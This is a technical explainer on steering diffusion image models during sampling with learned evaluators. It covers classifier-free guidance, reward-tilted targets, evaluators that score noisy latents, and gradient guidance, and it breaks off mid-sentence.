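# Steering diffusion models during sampling with learned evaluators: guiding one sample, rejecting seeds, restarting and resampling particles

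## How a diffusion model draws a sample, and what it means to steer it

A diffusion model is a neural network that generates images, video, protein structures or text by starting from random noise and removing the noise in steps. Most of the evidence on steering comes from text-to-image diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen 3. Their images resemble the training data but often have faults, such as a missing object that the prompt names, garbled lettering, or lower quality than the same model produces from a different random start. Developers can correct these faults by retraining the model or by steering it, which means leaving its weights unchanged and intervening while it produces a sample, with the help of an evaluator. The evaluator is a second network trained to score a sample for visual quality, agreement with the prompt or human preference. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues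 (2025) point out in *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation* that many steering methods need no training once a scoring function exists, and that they can still improve a model that developers have already fine-tuned.

### From noise to image

To train the model, developers take a clean sample z₀ and mix it with Gaussian noise ε, a set of independent random numbers with mean zero and variance one:

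z_t = α_t z₀ + σ_t ε

The time t runs from 0, where the sample is clean, to 1, where only noise remains. As t increases, α_t falls and σ_t rises. This is the forward process, and it involves no learning. *Entropy Rectifying Guidance for Diffusion and Flow Models* (2025) describes both classical diffusion and the newer flow-matching models with the same formula; the two differ in their schedules for α_t and σ_t. Flow matching uses α_t = 1 − t and σ_t = t, so at t = 0.3 the mixture is seven parts sample to three parts noise. Some papers run time in the other direction or count it in whole steps, but this makes no substantive difference.

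Large image models rarely add and remove noise directly on pixels. An encoder compresses the image into a smaller array of numbers, called the latent, and noise is added and removed there. A decoder then turns the finished latent z₀ back into an image x. Compression saves computation but makes steering harder. Ordinary evaluators score clean images, so a partly denoised latent z_t has no reward until the sampler has finished and the decoder has run. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) starts from this problem.

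The network receives z_t, the time t and the prompt c, and returns ε_θ(z_t, c), an estimate of the noise in the mixture. Training shrinks the squared distance between this estimate and the noise that actually went in. Subtracting the estimated noise and rescaling gives an estimate of the clean sample, the denoised estimate:

ẑ₀ = (z_t − σ_t ε_θ(z_t, c)) / α_t

Computing ẑ₀ takes one run of the network and can be done at every step. Many different clean samples could have produced the same z_t, and the prediction with the smallest expected squared error is their average, weighted by how probable each one is given z_t. Because the network is trained to minimize squared error, ẑ₀ approximates this average, E[z₀ | z_t], and need not resemble any single clean sample. Early in sampling, this average combines very different pictures. Papalampidi, Wiles and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Classifier-Free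 Diffusion Guidance via Online Feedback*, describe the decoded result as "clean but blurry".

Tweedie's formula expresses the same average through probability density. If p_t is the density of noisy latents at time t, then

E[z₀ | z_t] = (z_t + σ_t² ∇ log p_t(z_t)) / α_t

Here ∇ log p_t points in the direction in which the probability density of noisy latents increases fastest. The literature calls it the "score", but "density gradient" is clearer because evaluators also produce scores. The proof in *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (Lu, 2026) takes a few lines. The density p_t is a mixture of Gaussians, each centred on a scaled clean sample α_t z₀. At z_t, each Gaussian's gradient points toward its own centre, and Bayes' rule combines these gradients into one that points toward the average centre. Comparing the two formulas shows that the network's noise prediction is the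 density gradient multiplied by −σ_t, so adding a term to the density gradient is equivalent to shifting the denoised estimate.

Generation runs the process in reverse, from a draw of pure noise z₁, the seed. For a flow-matching model, Kim (2026), in *VaLoP*, writes one step from time t to an earlier time u as

z_u = (u/t) z_t + (1 − u/t) ẑ₀

A step from t = 0.5 to u = 0.4 produces a new latent that is four fifths the current latent and one fifth the denoised estimate ẑ₀. The network then runs on the new latent and returns another estimate, usually a sharper one. At u = 0 the latent equals ẑ₀, and the decoder turns it into the image. The early steps settle layout and broad content, while the late steps determine the legibility of lettering and any small artifacts.

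That step is deterministic, so the same seed always leads to the same image. It approximates an ordinary differential equation (ODE), whereas other samplers follow a stochastic differential equation (SDE). In the version that Lu derives, the SDE sampler doubles the ODE's density-gradient term and adds fresh noise at every step. With an exact density gradient, these two changes cancel, and both samplers yield the same distribution of latents at every t. Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026), in *Are we really tilting?*, give a family of such SDEs, one for each choice of how much noise to add. The noise-free member is popular because it works with a small number of large steps, as *Enhancing Image Layout Control with Loss-Guided Diffusion Models* (2024) observes.

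Lu warns against swapping ODE and SDE samplers without checking, because they give the same distribution of latents at each noise level but follow different paths. This matters for steering methods that copy a half-finished latent, since both copies end as the same image under an ODE sampler but drift apart under an SDE sampler. *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models* (Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) relies on such copying, so its text-to-image experiments use a sampler that adds noise at each of its 100 steps.

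### The guidance scale and the cost of a step

Most text-to-image systems already apply one kind of steering that needs no evaluator. In classifier-free guidance (CFG), which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced, a single network learns to denoise both with the prompt and, on a random share of training examples, without it. At each sampling step the network makes both predictions and the sampler combines them:

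ε̃ = ε_θ(z_t, ∅) + s (ε_θ(z_t, c) − ε_θ(z_t, ∅))

The symbol ∅ is an empty prompt and s is the CFG scale. At s = 0 the prompt has no effect, at s = 1 the result is the ordinary conditional prediction, and above 1 the sampler amplifies the difference the prompt makes. (Ho and Salimans write the same rule with a weight w = s − 1.) Singhal and colleagues kept the common default of s = 7.5.

High guidance scales reduce variety. When Ho and Salimans raised the scale from 1.1 to 5 on 64×64-pixel ImageNet pictures, the Inception score, which is high when a classifier recognises the images with confidence, rose from 66 to 260. But FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real images, worsened from 1.55 to 26.2.

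Each step thus needs a conditional and an unconditional prediction, so fifty steps with CFG take a hundred function evaluations. The number of function evaluations (NFE), the usual measure of compute, is how many times the diffusion network runs to produce an output. Papalampidi and colleagues describe the pair of predictions as one forward pass, which would halve the figure. Ho and Salimans allowed for the second prediction when they compared their 128×128 model with a rival guided by a separate classifier. At 256 steps, about as many as the rival used, their model reached an FID of 2.43 against the rival's 2.97. At 128 steps, which they considered the fair match for speed, their best FID was 3.02, slightly worse than the rival's. NFE also leaves out the decoder and the evaluator, which some steering methods run at every step.

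### The target of steering

Steering with an evaluator pulls toward a reward r(x), the score of the finished image. The obvious goal would be the image with the highest reward. But maximising the reward alone, as *Composing and Steering Diffusion Models with Generalized Feynman-Kac Correctors* (2026) puts the objection, would collapse the samples onto the reward's maximisers and throw away the information in the pretrained model. The standard target is instead the reward-tilted distribution,

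p∗(x) ∝ p(x) exp(λ r(x))

where p is the model's own distribution for the prompt, λ sets the strength of the tilt, and ∝ means "equal up to a constant Z that makes the probabilities sum to one". Suppose that one image in ten shows the right number of objects and earns a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0. With λ = 2 the share of correct images rises from 10% to 45%, and with λ = 5 to 94%. Among the correct images the model's original proportions stay as they were, so an unusual composition is still as rare, relative to the others, as it was before.

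There is a reason for choosing the exponential. Of all distributions q, the tilted one maximises the expected reward minus a penalty for leaving the original model:

E_q[r] − (1/λ) KL(q ‖ p)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q has moved from p. Lu's proof relies on the identity KL(q ‖ p∗) = KL(q ‖ p) − λ E_q[r] + log Z. The left side is never negative and is zero only when q equals p∗, so the penalised reward is highest there.

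λ determines how closely the tilted distribution resembles p. Singhal and colleagues use λ = 10 with ImageReward, a human-preference model whose scores they report as lying between −2 and 2. At that setting, scoring half a point higher multiplies an image's weight by about 150, and the best possible score multiplies it by e⁴⁰ relative to the worst. Although this is formally a tilt of p, in practice it is close to maximising the reward.

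### Scoring an unfinished sample

The reward belongs to finished images, while the sampler has to act on noisy latents. The bridge between them is the soft value of a noisy latent:

V_soft(z_t) = (1/λ) log E[exp(λ r(x)) | z_t]

The expectation is over the finished samples that could follow from z_t, weighted by their probability under the model. Uehara and colleagues call the soft value a look-ahead function and restate a theorem showing that knowing it would be enough to solve the steering problem. If each reverse step draws the next latent from the model's own step distribution, reweighted by exp(λ V_soft) at that latent, the finished samples follow p∗ exactly. In the continuous version, the sampler adds λ ∇V_soft to the density gradient.

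*Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees* (2026) calls the exact function typically intractable and works with an estimate, as practical methods generally do. Dandapanthula and Boffi cite proofs that exact tilting is NP-hard even for certain quadratic rewards. Uehara and colleagues add that even with the exact function, the reweighting requires a sum over every possible next latent.

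A common simplification is to drop the exponential and use the plain expected reward, which is the value function in the ordinary sense:

V(z_t) = E[r(x) | z_t]

For small λ, the soft and plain values are nearly equal; to leading order, they differ by λ/2 times the variance of the reward given z_t. For large λ, they can rank latents differently. For example, if one latent always leads to a reward of 0.6 and another leads to 0 or 1 with equal probability, the plain value ranks the first higher, 0.6 to 0.5. At λ = 10, the soft value ranks the second higher, 0.93 to 0.6. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* still trains its network on the plain value because training was more stable.

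CFG also differs from an exact tilt in whether it averages first or last. To compare them, let the reward be r(x) = log p(c | x), which measures how well x matches the prompt, and let λ be the CFG scale. Lu shows that the two agree only at a scale of 1. At other scales, CFG averages the match probabilities and then raises the average to a power, while an exact tilt raises each probability to that power before averaging. If two equally likely outcomes match the prompt with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, then at a scale of 2 CFG uses 0.5² = 0.25 and the exact tilt uses (0.9² + 0.1²)/2 = 0.41.

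Even the plain value is an average over images the sampler has not yet finished. It can be estimated by finishing several random runs from z_t and averaging their rewards, but each run takes all the remaining steps. A faster method is to decode the denoised estimate and score that single image. This gives the reward of an average instead of the average reward, and the two can differ greatly. Suppose the finished sample is a single number, +1 or −1 with equal odds, and the reward is its square. The expected reward is 1 because both outcomes have reward 1, but the denoised estimate is 0, so its reward is 0.

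This discrepancy is the Jensen gap. It vanishes when the reward is linear in the sample. For the squared reward it equals the variance of the outcome given z_t, so it closes as the noise falls. With the flow-matching schedule and a latent at z_t = α_t, where an outcome of +1 would put it without noise, the denoised estimate is 0.06 at t = 0.8, 0.76 at t = 0.5 and almost exactly 1 at t = 0.2. The rewards of these estimates are 0.004, 0.58 and 1, while the true expected reward is 1 throughout. If the reward is minus the square, the gap changes sign and the estimate scores higher than anything the model will produce. The same problem arises in an image when a cup may end up on the left or the right of a table. The average shows two faint cups, so the evaluator scores a picture that the model will never produce. Kim finds the
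problem at high noise, where the coarse structure is still undecided and steering could help most. An evaluator trained directly on noisy latents doesn't need the average, but it has errors of its own.

A sampler can use an estimate of the value in several ways. It can steer a single sample, either by following the gradient of the evaluator's score (gradient guidance) or by picking the CFG scale that scores best at each step. It can start from many seeds and reject the poor ones partway through. In the limiting case, best-of-N, it finishes all N samples and keeps the one with the highest reward. It can also add noise to a low-scoring latent and denoise it again. Or it can carry a group of samples, called particles, and resample them at intervals, copying some and dropping others according to weights called potentials.

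## Evaluators that score noisy latents, and how early they can be trusted

Ordinary evaluators fail on noisy latents because they were trained on clean images. Many are built on CLIP, which has an image encoder and a text encoder. Each encoder turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the score is high when the two embeddings point in similar directions. Preference models such as ImageReward are also trained on people's choices between images. A noisy latent has a different shape from the images these evaluators take as input, and decoding it produces noise unlike anything in their training data.

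Scoring the decoded denoised estimate instead needs no training, works with any reward, and keeps everything the scorer learned from clean images. Besides the Jensen gap, it has two other drawbacks. Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, point out that CLIP and BLIP, another image-text network, often can't judge the blurry early pictures, so a scorer needs extra training to handle them. Decoding also takes a lot of computation. By Papalampidi and colleagues' figures for their larger test model, decoding and scoring one estimate takes about 1,510 billion arithmetic operations, two thirds of what a denoising step takes, compared with 5 billion for an evaluator that scores the latent directly.

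The simplest way to train such an evaluator is to add noise to the latent of a clean image and have a network predict the image's reward from the result, with squared error as the loss. The best prediction under this loss is the average reward given the noisy latent, just as the denoiser's best prediction is an average of images. In principle, the network therefore learns the value function, but in practice it may be much less accurate than the scorer it replaces.

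### Google DeepMind's five evaluators

Papalampidi and colleagues at Google DeepMind derived five evaluators from one CLIP model with 194 million parameters, pretrained on clean images and their captions from WebLI, a large web dataset. The input layer of CLIP's image encoder cuts a picture into patches and converts each patch into a vector. The researchers replaced it with a new, randomly initialised layer that cuts up the latent instead, giving 256 patches for a 512×512-pixel image. They also gave the encoder the timestep so that it can account for the amount of noise.

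They then fine-tuned the whole model on WebLI latents, adding noise on a schedule similar to the one used in diffusion training. They used CLIP's usual contrastive loss, which trains the model to match each noisy latent to its own caption better than to the other captions in the batch. Training ran for 90,000 steps of 512 pairs each and took a day and a half on 64 Google TPU v5e chips, or about 2,300 chip-hours. This produced the alignment evaluator, whose score is the product of the latent's embedding and the prompt's. The other four evaluators start from it and need only about 10,000 more steps each.

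The discriminator judges visual quality by estimating whether a latent comes from a real photograph or from the generator. It consists of the alignment evaluator's image encoder with a classification head, and it learned from real and generated images for MS-COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs. The paper prints its score as

e = −log [p / (1 − p)]

and defines p as the probability that the image is real. Read literally, this formula favours unrealistic images. A latent with p = 0.9 scores −2.2 and one with p = 0.1 scores +2.2, while the sampler keeps whichever candidate scores highest. The results contradict that reading, since selection with the discriminator moves the generated images closer to real ones. Either the minus sign is a misprint or p stands for the probability that the image is generated. In words, the score that fits the results is the log odds that the latent comes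 from a real image. For an ideal classifier that saw equal numbers of both kinds, p/(1 − p) is the density of real images' noisy latents divided by the density of generated ones. A high score then marks a latent of a kind that the generator produces too rarely.

The researchers trained the preference reward on pairs of images generated for the same prompt, in which people had marked the one they preferred overall. Each image's score is its CLIP similarity to the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model turns two positive scores into the probability that the first image is preferred, s₁/(s₁ + s₂), and training raises this probability for the image that people chose. For example, similarities of 0.30 and 0.25 give the first image a 55% chance of being preferred.

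The text-rendering evaluator learns to predict, from the noisy latent, the score that an optical character recognition (OCR) model gives the lettering in the generated image. It uses a squared-error loss and an extra head that combines the image and text embeddings. For counting, the researchers returned to the contrastive loss and fine-tuned on 100,000 images of countable objects, with captions that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten to give the correct numbers.

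Each of the five evaluators works in only one latent space, so the team had to train one set for its Stable Diffusion variants and another for Imagen 3. There, the evaluators are mainly used to pick the CFG scale at each step.

### Evaluators built on the diffusion network

Four designs from 2026 build the evaluator on the diffusion network because the features inside a denoiser already work at every noise level, whereas a CLIP model has to be trained to process noisy latents. Most of these networks are transformers, which represent an image as a sequence of vectors called tokens and pass it through a stack of blocks.

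The noisier two latents are, the harder it is to tell which of the two images people would prefer. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, build this into the loss for DiNa-LRM, a preference model on top of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open image model with about 2 billion parameters. They take two images that people have compared, add the same noise to both latents, and have the model score each one. If r₊ is the score of the preferred image and r₋ that of the other, the model's probability for the human choice is

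P = Φ((r₊ − r₋) / √(2v(t))), with v(t) = 2σ_t² + 0.01

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and v(t) is the assumed uncertainty of each score, which grows with the noise. When the preferred image scores 0.5 higher, the predicted probability of that preference is nearly 100% at t = 0, 73% at t = 0.4 and 62% at t = 0.8. Very noisy pairs, which contain little information, therefore disrupt training less. Training took one pass over about 800,000 human comparisons on eight GPUs. Tying the uncertainty to the noise modestly raised average accuracy on four benchmarks of human choices, from 70.7% to 71.5%. Liu and colleagues designed the model mainly to judge finished images, and they add some noise back to these images before scoring them.

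*Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* uses no preference labels. Its evaluator, StitchVM, joins the first blocks of a denoiser to the later blocks of an existing reward model. The denoiser processes the noisy latent, a small stitching layer converts its features into the form the reward model uses, and the remaining reward model blocks compute the score. To choose where to join the two models, the researchers took 200 images and, for each candidate pair of blocks, fitted a linear map from the denoiser's features of the noisy latent to the reward model's features of the clean image. They kept the pair with the smallest error. Only joins at the reward model's early blocks were suitable, since joins at deeper blocks fitted poorly and still predicted badly after further training.

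The denoiser stays frozen while the stitching layer and the reward model's blocks are briefly fine-tuned on unlabelled images. They learn to match the internal features and embeddings that the original reward model computes for the clean image, so the text encoder takes no part in the training. Training takes 7 to 10 hours on a single GH200 GPU for 512×512 images and 24 to 32 hours for 1024×1024. That is a small fraction of the chip time DeepMind used for its alignment evaluator, although the chips differ too much for an exact ratio. StitchVM also did better than NoisyCLIP, an adaptation of CLIP to noisy latents that resembles DeepMind's approach and that the researchers trained on the 400 million image-text pairs of LAION-400M. A version of StitchVM stitched to the latent encoder instead of the denoiser collapsed at high noise, which suggests that the denoiser's features account for much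 of the result.

Liang and colleagues train their evaluator, which they call a critic, on the generator's own runs instead of on a collection of images. They score each finished image and train the critic to predict that reward from the latents along the way. The critic starts as a copy of the diffusion model. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, they add a learnable query token at three depths to gather information from the image tokens, and a small network converts the three results into one number.

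The critic's first purpose is to help fine-tune the generator by reinforcement learning, and the two networks train together. The generator reached 0.64 on GenEval, a test of whether the right objects appear in the right numbers and colours, when the critic was trained alone first, and 0.54 when joint training began with an untrained critic. Liang and colleagues also trained generators with pixel-based critics, which score decoded estimates. The best of these critics brought the generator to 0.361 on the preference score HPSv2.1, compared with 0.391 for the latent critic. This is indirect evidence about the critic's accuracy, since many other things affect the results of reinforcement learning.

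In *Latent Reward Registers for Diffusion Preference Alignment*, Feng, Guan and colleagues (2026) leave the diffusion network unchanged and add 32 learnable tokens, called registers, that pass through its first 12 blocks beside the image tokens. The registers can attend to the image and prompt tokens, but those tokens cannot attend to the registers, so the denoising prediction does not change. A small head turns the registers into two scores, one imitating ImageReward and the other imitating HPSv3, a preference model built on a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model. The researchers trained 147.6 million parameters on about 30,700 prompts with four images each, using the two reward models' rankings of the clean images as labels and the loss from DiNa-LRM. Removing the registers lowered average accuracy by four points.

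These training targets determine how a sampler can use the scores. StitchVM and the critic learn to predict a reward, so their outputs approximate the value function. DiNa-LRM and the registers learn only which of two latents should score higher. Both latents in a training pair have the same noise level, so adding any function of t to the score would leave the loss unchanged. Such scores can rank samples at one step, but they can rise from one step to the next without the sample improving. The two latents also contain the same noise, whereas the seeds a sampler compares contain different noise, so training does little to make the score insensitive to those differences.

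### Choosing the best of four partway through

To find out how early an alignment score is useful, Papalampidi and colleagues generated batches of four images per prompt, scored them at a chosen point during sampling, and kept the best. They used two variants of Stable Diffusion, with 865 million and 2 billion parameters. They compared two scorers, their latent alignment evaluator and an ordinary CLIP model applied to the decoded denoised estimate. They judged the selected images by the Gecko score, a slower measure of agreement with the prompt based on answering questions about the image. They ran a similar test with the discriminator and measured FID, for which lower is better.

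| Model and scorer | Measure | No selection | At 25% | At 50% | At 75% | At 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, latent CLIP | Gecko | 37.6 | 39.7 | 41.4 | 43.0 | 43.0 |
| Small, pixel CLIP | Gecko | 37.6 | 43.4 | 44.6 | 44.7 | 45.1 |
| Large, latent CLIP | Gecko | 42.9 | 45.9 | 45.2 | 46.6 | 46.0 |
| Large, pixel CLIP | Gecko | 42.9 | 47.1 | 48.9 | 48.4 | 48.6 |
| Large, latent discriminator | FID | 29.2 | 27.6 | 27.4 | 27.0 | 26.8 |

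On the large model, selection after a quarter of the sampling steps raises the Gecko score from 42.9 to 45.9 with the latent scorer and to 47.1 with the pixel scorer. The pixel scorer's gain is 4.2 of the 5.7 points it gains on finished images, and the latent scorer's is 3.0 of 3.1. However, the latent scorer's results fall and rise again between stages, so differences of about a point probably mean little. On the small model, the latent scorer's early choices are much less useful, gaining 2.1 points after a quarter of the steps compared with 5.4 at the end.

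On both models, the pixel scorer does better at 25% than the latent scorer does at any stage. Blur in the denoised estimate seems to matter less than one might expect for judging coarse agreement with the prompt. The latent scorer also trails on finished samples, by 2.1 points on the small model and 2.6 on the large one, so noise cannot be the only cause. The compressed latent may lack detail that CLIP uses, or fine-tuning may have erased some of what CLIP had learned, but the experiment does not separate these explanations. The latent scorer does need less compute, which makes it practical to score several candidates at every step.

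The discriminator follows a similar pattern. Selection at 25% lowers FID by 1.6, two thirds of the improvement available at the end. The paper attributes these figures to MS-COCO prompts in its table but to Gecko prompts in its text. MS-COCO is more likely, because the researchers chose it to provide the real images that FID needs for comparison.

### Preference, lettering and small flaws

A quarter of the way through sampling, a latent can show that an object is missing, but it does not yet contain readable letters. Papalampidi and colleagues found a useful signal for human preference and text rendering only in the last third of denoising. They therefore trained these two evaluators with a loss weight of only 0.05 on latents from the first two thirds, rising to 1 at the end of denoising. Early scores from these evaluators deserve little trust, because early latents contain little of what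 the evaluators measure and training gave those latents little weight.

The discriminator had a different limit. It worked on the Stable Diffusion variants, but in early experiments on Imagen 3 it didn't measure visual quality well enough, so the team used the preference reward instead. They suspect that Imagen 3's images are already so realistic that only small artifacts and questions of taste remain, which a discriminator has trouble predicting. The density ratio suggests the same explanation. As a generator approaches the distribution of real images, the ratio approaches 1 for every latent, so the scores vary less from one latent to another.

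Evaluators built on diffusion features can predict human preferences at much higher noise. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* reports how often HPSv3, stitched to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, agrees with people about which of two images is better. Random guessing would agree 50% of the time.

| Benchmark | Original HPSv3, clean image | t = 0.1 | t = 0.25 | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
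|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPDv2 | 85.5% | 85.0% | 84.9% | 84.5% | 80.9% | 75.7% |
| ImageReward | 67.8% | 68.2% | 67.8% | 67.6% | 64.2% | 59.7% |

Up to t = 0.5, noise lowers accuracy by at most about one point. At t = 0.9, the stitched model keeps nearly three quarters of its advantage over guessing on HPDv2 and a little over half on ImageReward.

Feng and colleagues tested at t = 0.8 on 54,170 pairs from four benchmarks. The sum of the two register scores was right 68.3% of the time on average, compared with 66.5% for DiNa-LRM and 65.0% for Diffusion Probe, which reads early attention maps. The original HPSv3 reaches 74.8% on clean images. On HPDv2 and ImageReward, the registers score 78.1% and 63.1%. These scores lie between StitchVM's results at t = 0.75 and t = 0.9, so neither design is clearly ahead, but the registers are much lighter because the stitched HPSv3 keeps its large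 language model.

The registers' rankings of 800 images correlate at 0.76 to 0.83 with those of the reward models they imitate, and the correlation is about the same at t = 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. This stability is useful for early steering, but the registers are still only approximate copies of the reward models when there is hardly any noise. Similarly, DeepMind's latent scorer does worse than the pixel scorer on finished samples.

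DiNa-LRM is most accurate between t = 0.3 and t = 0.7 and gets worse toward both t = 0 and t = 0.8, so less noise does not always help. Liu and colleagues suggest that diffusion features at intermediate noise best balance preserving the content with separating good images from bad ones. Combining features from t = 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 raised the average accuracy from 71.5% to 72.5%. They also warn that a latent-space evaluator may underweight flaws visible only in pixels.

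DeepMind's finding that preference emerges in the last third of the timesteps seems to conflict with accuracies of 76% at t = 0.9. Part of the difference may come from the networks, as DeepMind adapted a small CLIP model while the later designs use the features of a large denoiser. Noise schedules also differ, so a third of the timesteps need not correspond to t = 0.33 in a flow-matching model. The tests differ too. Benchmark pairs often come from different image generators and can differ in composition or overall quality, which can still be detected under heavy noise. A sampler usually chooses between candidates from one model, which can be much more alike, so high accuracy on benchmark pairs is weak evidence that an evaluator can choose between two similar seeds early on.

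### From noised images to the sampler's own latents

DeepMind's selection test used latents from sampling runs. The accuracy figures for StitchVM, DiNa-LRM and the registers come from finished images with added noise, and an evaluator that does well on these images can do worse during sampling.

At t = 1 a noised image retains nothing of the original, so the best prediction for an evaluator trained on noised images is the same for every seed. With an ODE sampler, however, the seed determines the finished image and hence its reward. An evaluator can learn this connection only from complete sampling runs.

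Kim identifies a second problem, which affects value models such as StitchVM. StitchVM learned from photographs and images in existing datasets, with an empty prompt in the denoiser, while the sampler produces images for a particular prompt. Let q be the distribution of the training images, p that of the generator's images, and q_t and p_t the same distributions after the addition of noise. Kim measures the resulting mismatch as

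Δ_t = KL(p ‖ q) − KL(p_t ‖ q_t)

and shows that, if the evaluator has fitted its training data perfectly and all rewards lie between −B and B, its average error is at most B√(2Δ_t). At t = 0 the two terms cancel and the bound is zero. As the noise grows, p_t and q_t become more alike, the second term shrinks, and the bound rises until, at t = 1, the mismatch equals the whole difference between p and q.

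A nearly clean latent already shows what the final image will be, so the evaluator's training data hardly matters. A very noisy latent contains little information about the image, so the evaluator predicts something close to the average reward of its training set. If the training images have an average reward of 0.2 and the generator's images for the prompt average 0.8, the prediction at high noise will be close to 0.2. This error changes the ranking of seeds only if it varies between latents, which is likely when the training set contains few images of the kind that the prompt requests. Errors that vary also affect gradients. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, Kim found that a guided step with StitchVM raised the preference score less than half as much at high noise as at low noise.

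Training on the generator's own samples, as Liang and colleagues do, removes this mismatch but makes the training target noisier. When the sampler adds fresh noise, the same early latent can lead to a good image in one run and a poor one in another, and each run provides only one outcome for training. Kim notes that the variance of the target grows, on average, with the noise level, so this kind of evaluator needs the most training runs for the early steps, where a judgment would save the most computation. It also has to be updated whenever further fine-tuning changes the generator's images, because the rewards it learned to predict change with them.

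## Steering one sample with the evaluator's gradient

A score alone can rank latents but does not show how to improve one. Because evaluators are neural networks, backpropagation can compute the gradient of the score with respect to the latent. This gradient gives how much the score would change if any one of the latent's many thousands of numbers rose slightly. Gradient guidance adds a multiple of the gradient at each denoising step, so the sample moves toward a higher score while the diffusion model removes its noise.

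Supporters of guidance argue that it uses computation better than search does. Best-of-N and particle methods generate many candidates and discard most of them, and Kim points out that the computation they need grows with the number of candidates. Guidance works on the one sample the user will receive, and every step can improve it, even if the seed was poor. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2026) add in *Lookahead Sample Reward Guidance for Test-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models* that image services often show four images for one prompt. Four guided samples are independent, so all of them can score well and still differ. Resampling four particles tends to produce four nearly identical images, and best-of-four returns only one image.

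Guiding a sample this way depends on the evaluator's gradient pointing toward better samples. Training usually fits the evaluator's scores to rewards or rankings but doesn't fit its gradient directly, so an evaluator that ranks samples well may still give a poor direction for improving them.

### From classifiers to rewards

In *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (2021), Dhariwal and Nichol trained a classifier on noisy ImageNet pictures and used its gradient to steer a diffusion model toward a chosen class y. Their sampler draws each less noisy image from a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ. Ideally, it would multiply this Gaussian by p(y | z_t), the classifier's probability for the class, but sampling from the product is generally intractable. If the steps are small, however, the logarithm of that probability is almost a straight line across the width of the Gaussian. Multiplying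 a Gaussian by the exponential of a straight line only moves its mean:

μ′ = μ + s Σ ∇ log p(y | z_t)

The derivation gives a strength of s = 1, which was too weak for a model trained without class labels. At that strength, the classifier gave the finished images a probability of about 50% for the intended class, but they did not look like it. At s = 10, the probability approached 100% and the images matched the class. FID was 26.2 without guidance, 33.0 at s = 1 and 12.0 at s = 10. A model that received the class label as an input did better at s = 1 than at s = 10. Its FID was 10.9 without guidance, 4.6 at s = 1 and 9.1 at s = 10. Researchers therefore had to find the best strength by experiment, as they still do for most guidance methods.

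*GLIDE* (2021) replaced the classifier with CLIP, so any caption could replace the class label. Sampling followed the gradient of the dot product of the image and caption embeddings. Ordinary CLIP models can also guide a diffusion model, but a CLIP model trained on noisy images did better, without extra tricks such as data augmentation. Ho and Salimans showed that classifier-free guidance (CFG) could achieve an effect similar to classifier guidance without a classifier. Evaluator gradients remained useful for goals that are hard to put in a prompt, such as visual quality.

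*Refining Generative Process with Discriminator Guidance in Score-based Diffusion Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses a discriminator's gradient to correct the generator's errors. An ideal discriminator's log odds equal the logarithm of the real-to-generated density ratio, so their gradient is the log-density gradient of real images minus that of generated images. Adding it to the model's log-density gradient cancels the generated-image term and leaves the gradient for real images. Discriminator guidance therefore has a natural strength of 1 and a clear stopping point, which a preference score lacks. On 256×256-pixel ImageNet, the method reached an FID of 1.83, close to the 1.68 of real validation images.

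Current samplers usually work with a noise or velocity prediction instead of μ and Σ. Let g_t be an estimate of ∇V(z_t), the gradient of the value function. For a network that predicts noise, the guided prediction is

ε̂ = ε_θ(z_t, c) − λ σ_t g_t

This adds λ g_t to the density gradient. Flow-matching models predict the velocity v = ε − z₀, which points from the clean sample toward the noise. Their guided prediction is

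v̂ = v_θ(z_t, c) − λ (t / (1 − t)) g_t

Both changes move the denoised estimate by λ (σ_t² / α_t) g_t. With the flow-matching schedule, the factor σ_t² / α_t is 3.2 at t = 0.8 and 0.05 at t = 0.2. Many practical methods omit this factor. They take the ordinary step and add η g_t, with a strength η that researchers tune for each reward. This is convenient, but η no longer corresponds to a particular λ, so the target distribution of the samples is unknown.

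### Two ways to compute the gradient

Diffusion posterior sampling (DPS), which Hyungjin Chung and colleagues published in 2023, needs no evaluator for noisy latents. They designed it for inverse problems, in which the goal is to recover an image from an incomplete or distorted measurement. *Diffusion Graph Posterior Sampling for Nonlinear Inverse Problems* (2026) applies it to electrical impedance tomography, which reconstructs the inside of an object from electrical measurements at its surface. By Bayes' rule, the density gradient given a measurement y is a sum of two terms:

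∇ log p_t(z_t | y) = ∇ log p_t(z_t) + ∇ log p_t(y | z_t)

The diffusion model supplies the first term. DPS approximates the second by checking how well the denoised estimate fits the measurement. With a reward in place of this fit, the same method steers an image model. Each step proceeds as follows:

1. Run the diffusion network on z_t and compute the denoised estimate ẑ₀.
2. Decode ẑ₀ and score the resulting image.
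3. Backpropagate the score through the reward model, the decoder and the diffusion network to find its gradient with respect to z_t.
4. Take the ordinary denoising step and add η times the gradient.

If r includes the decoder, the gradient is

g_DPS = D_tᵀ ∇r(ẑ₀)

where D_t is the Jacobian of the denoised estimate, a matrix of how much each number in ẑ₀ changes with each number in z_t. DPS works immediately with any differentiable reward. *Gaussian is All You Need* (2024) notes its two main weaknesses. The approximation can be inaccurate at high noise, and backpropagating through the diffusion network takes a lot of time and memory.

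The alternative is to differentiate an evaluator that takes the noisy latent directly. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* replaces the DPS gradient with ∇V_ψ(z_t, t), where V_ψ is the StitchVM value model. Backpropagation then passes only through StitchVM, and the evaluator doesn't have to score a blurred average. This method requires a separate evaluator for each reward and each latent space.

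Feng and colleagues guide with the gradient of their register scores. These scores can drift from one noise level to the next, but the drift does no harm here, because a term that depends only on t has no gradient in z_t. They also discard the length of the gradient and make the correction proportional to the ordinary step:

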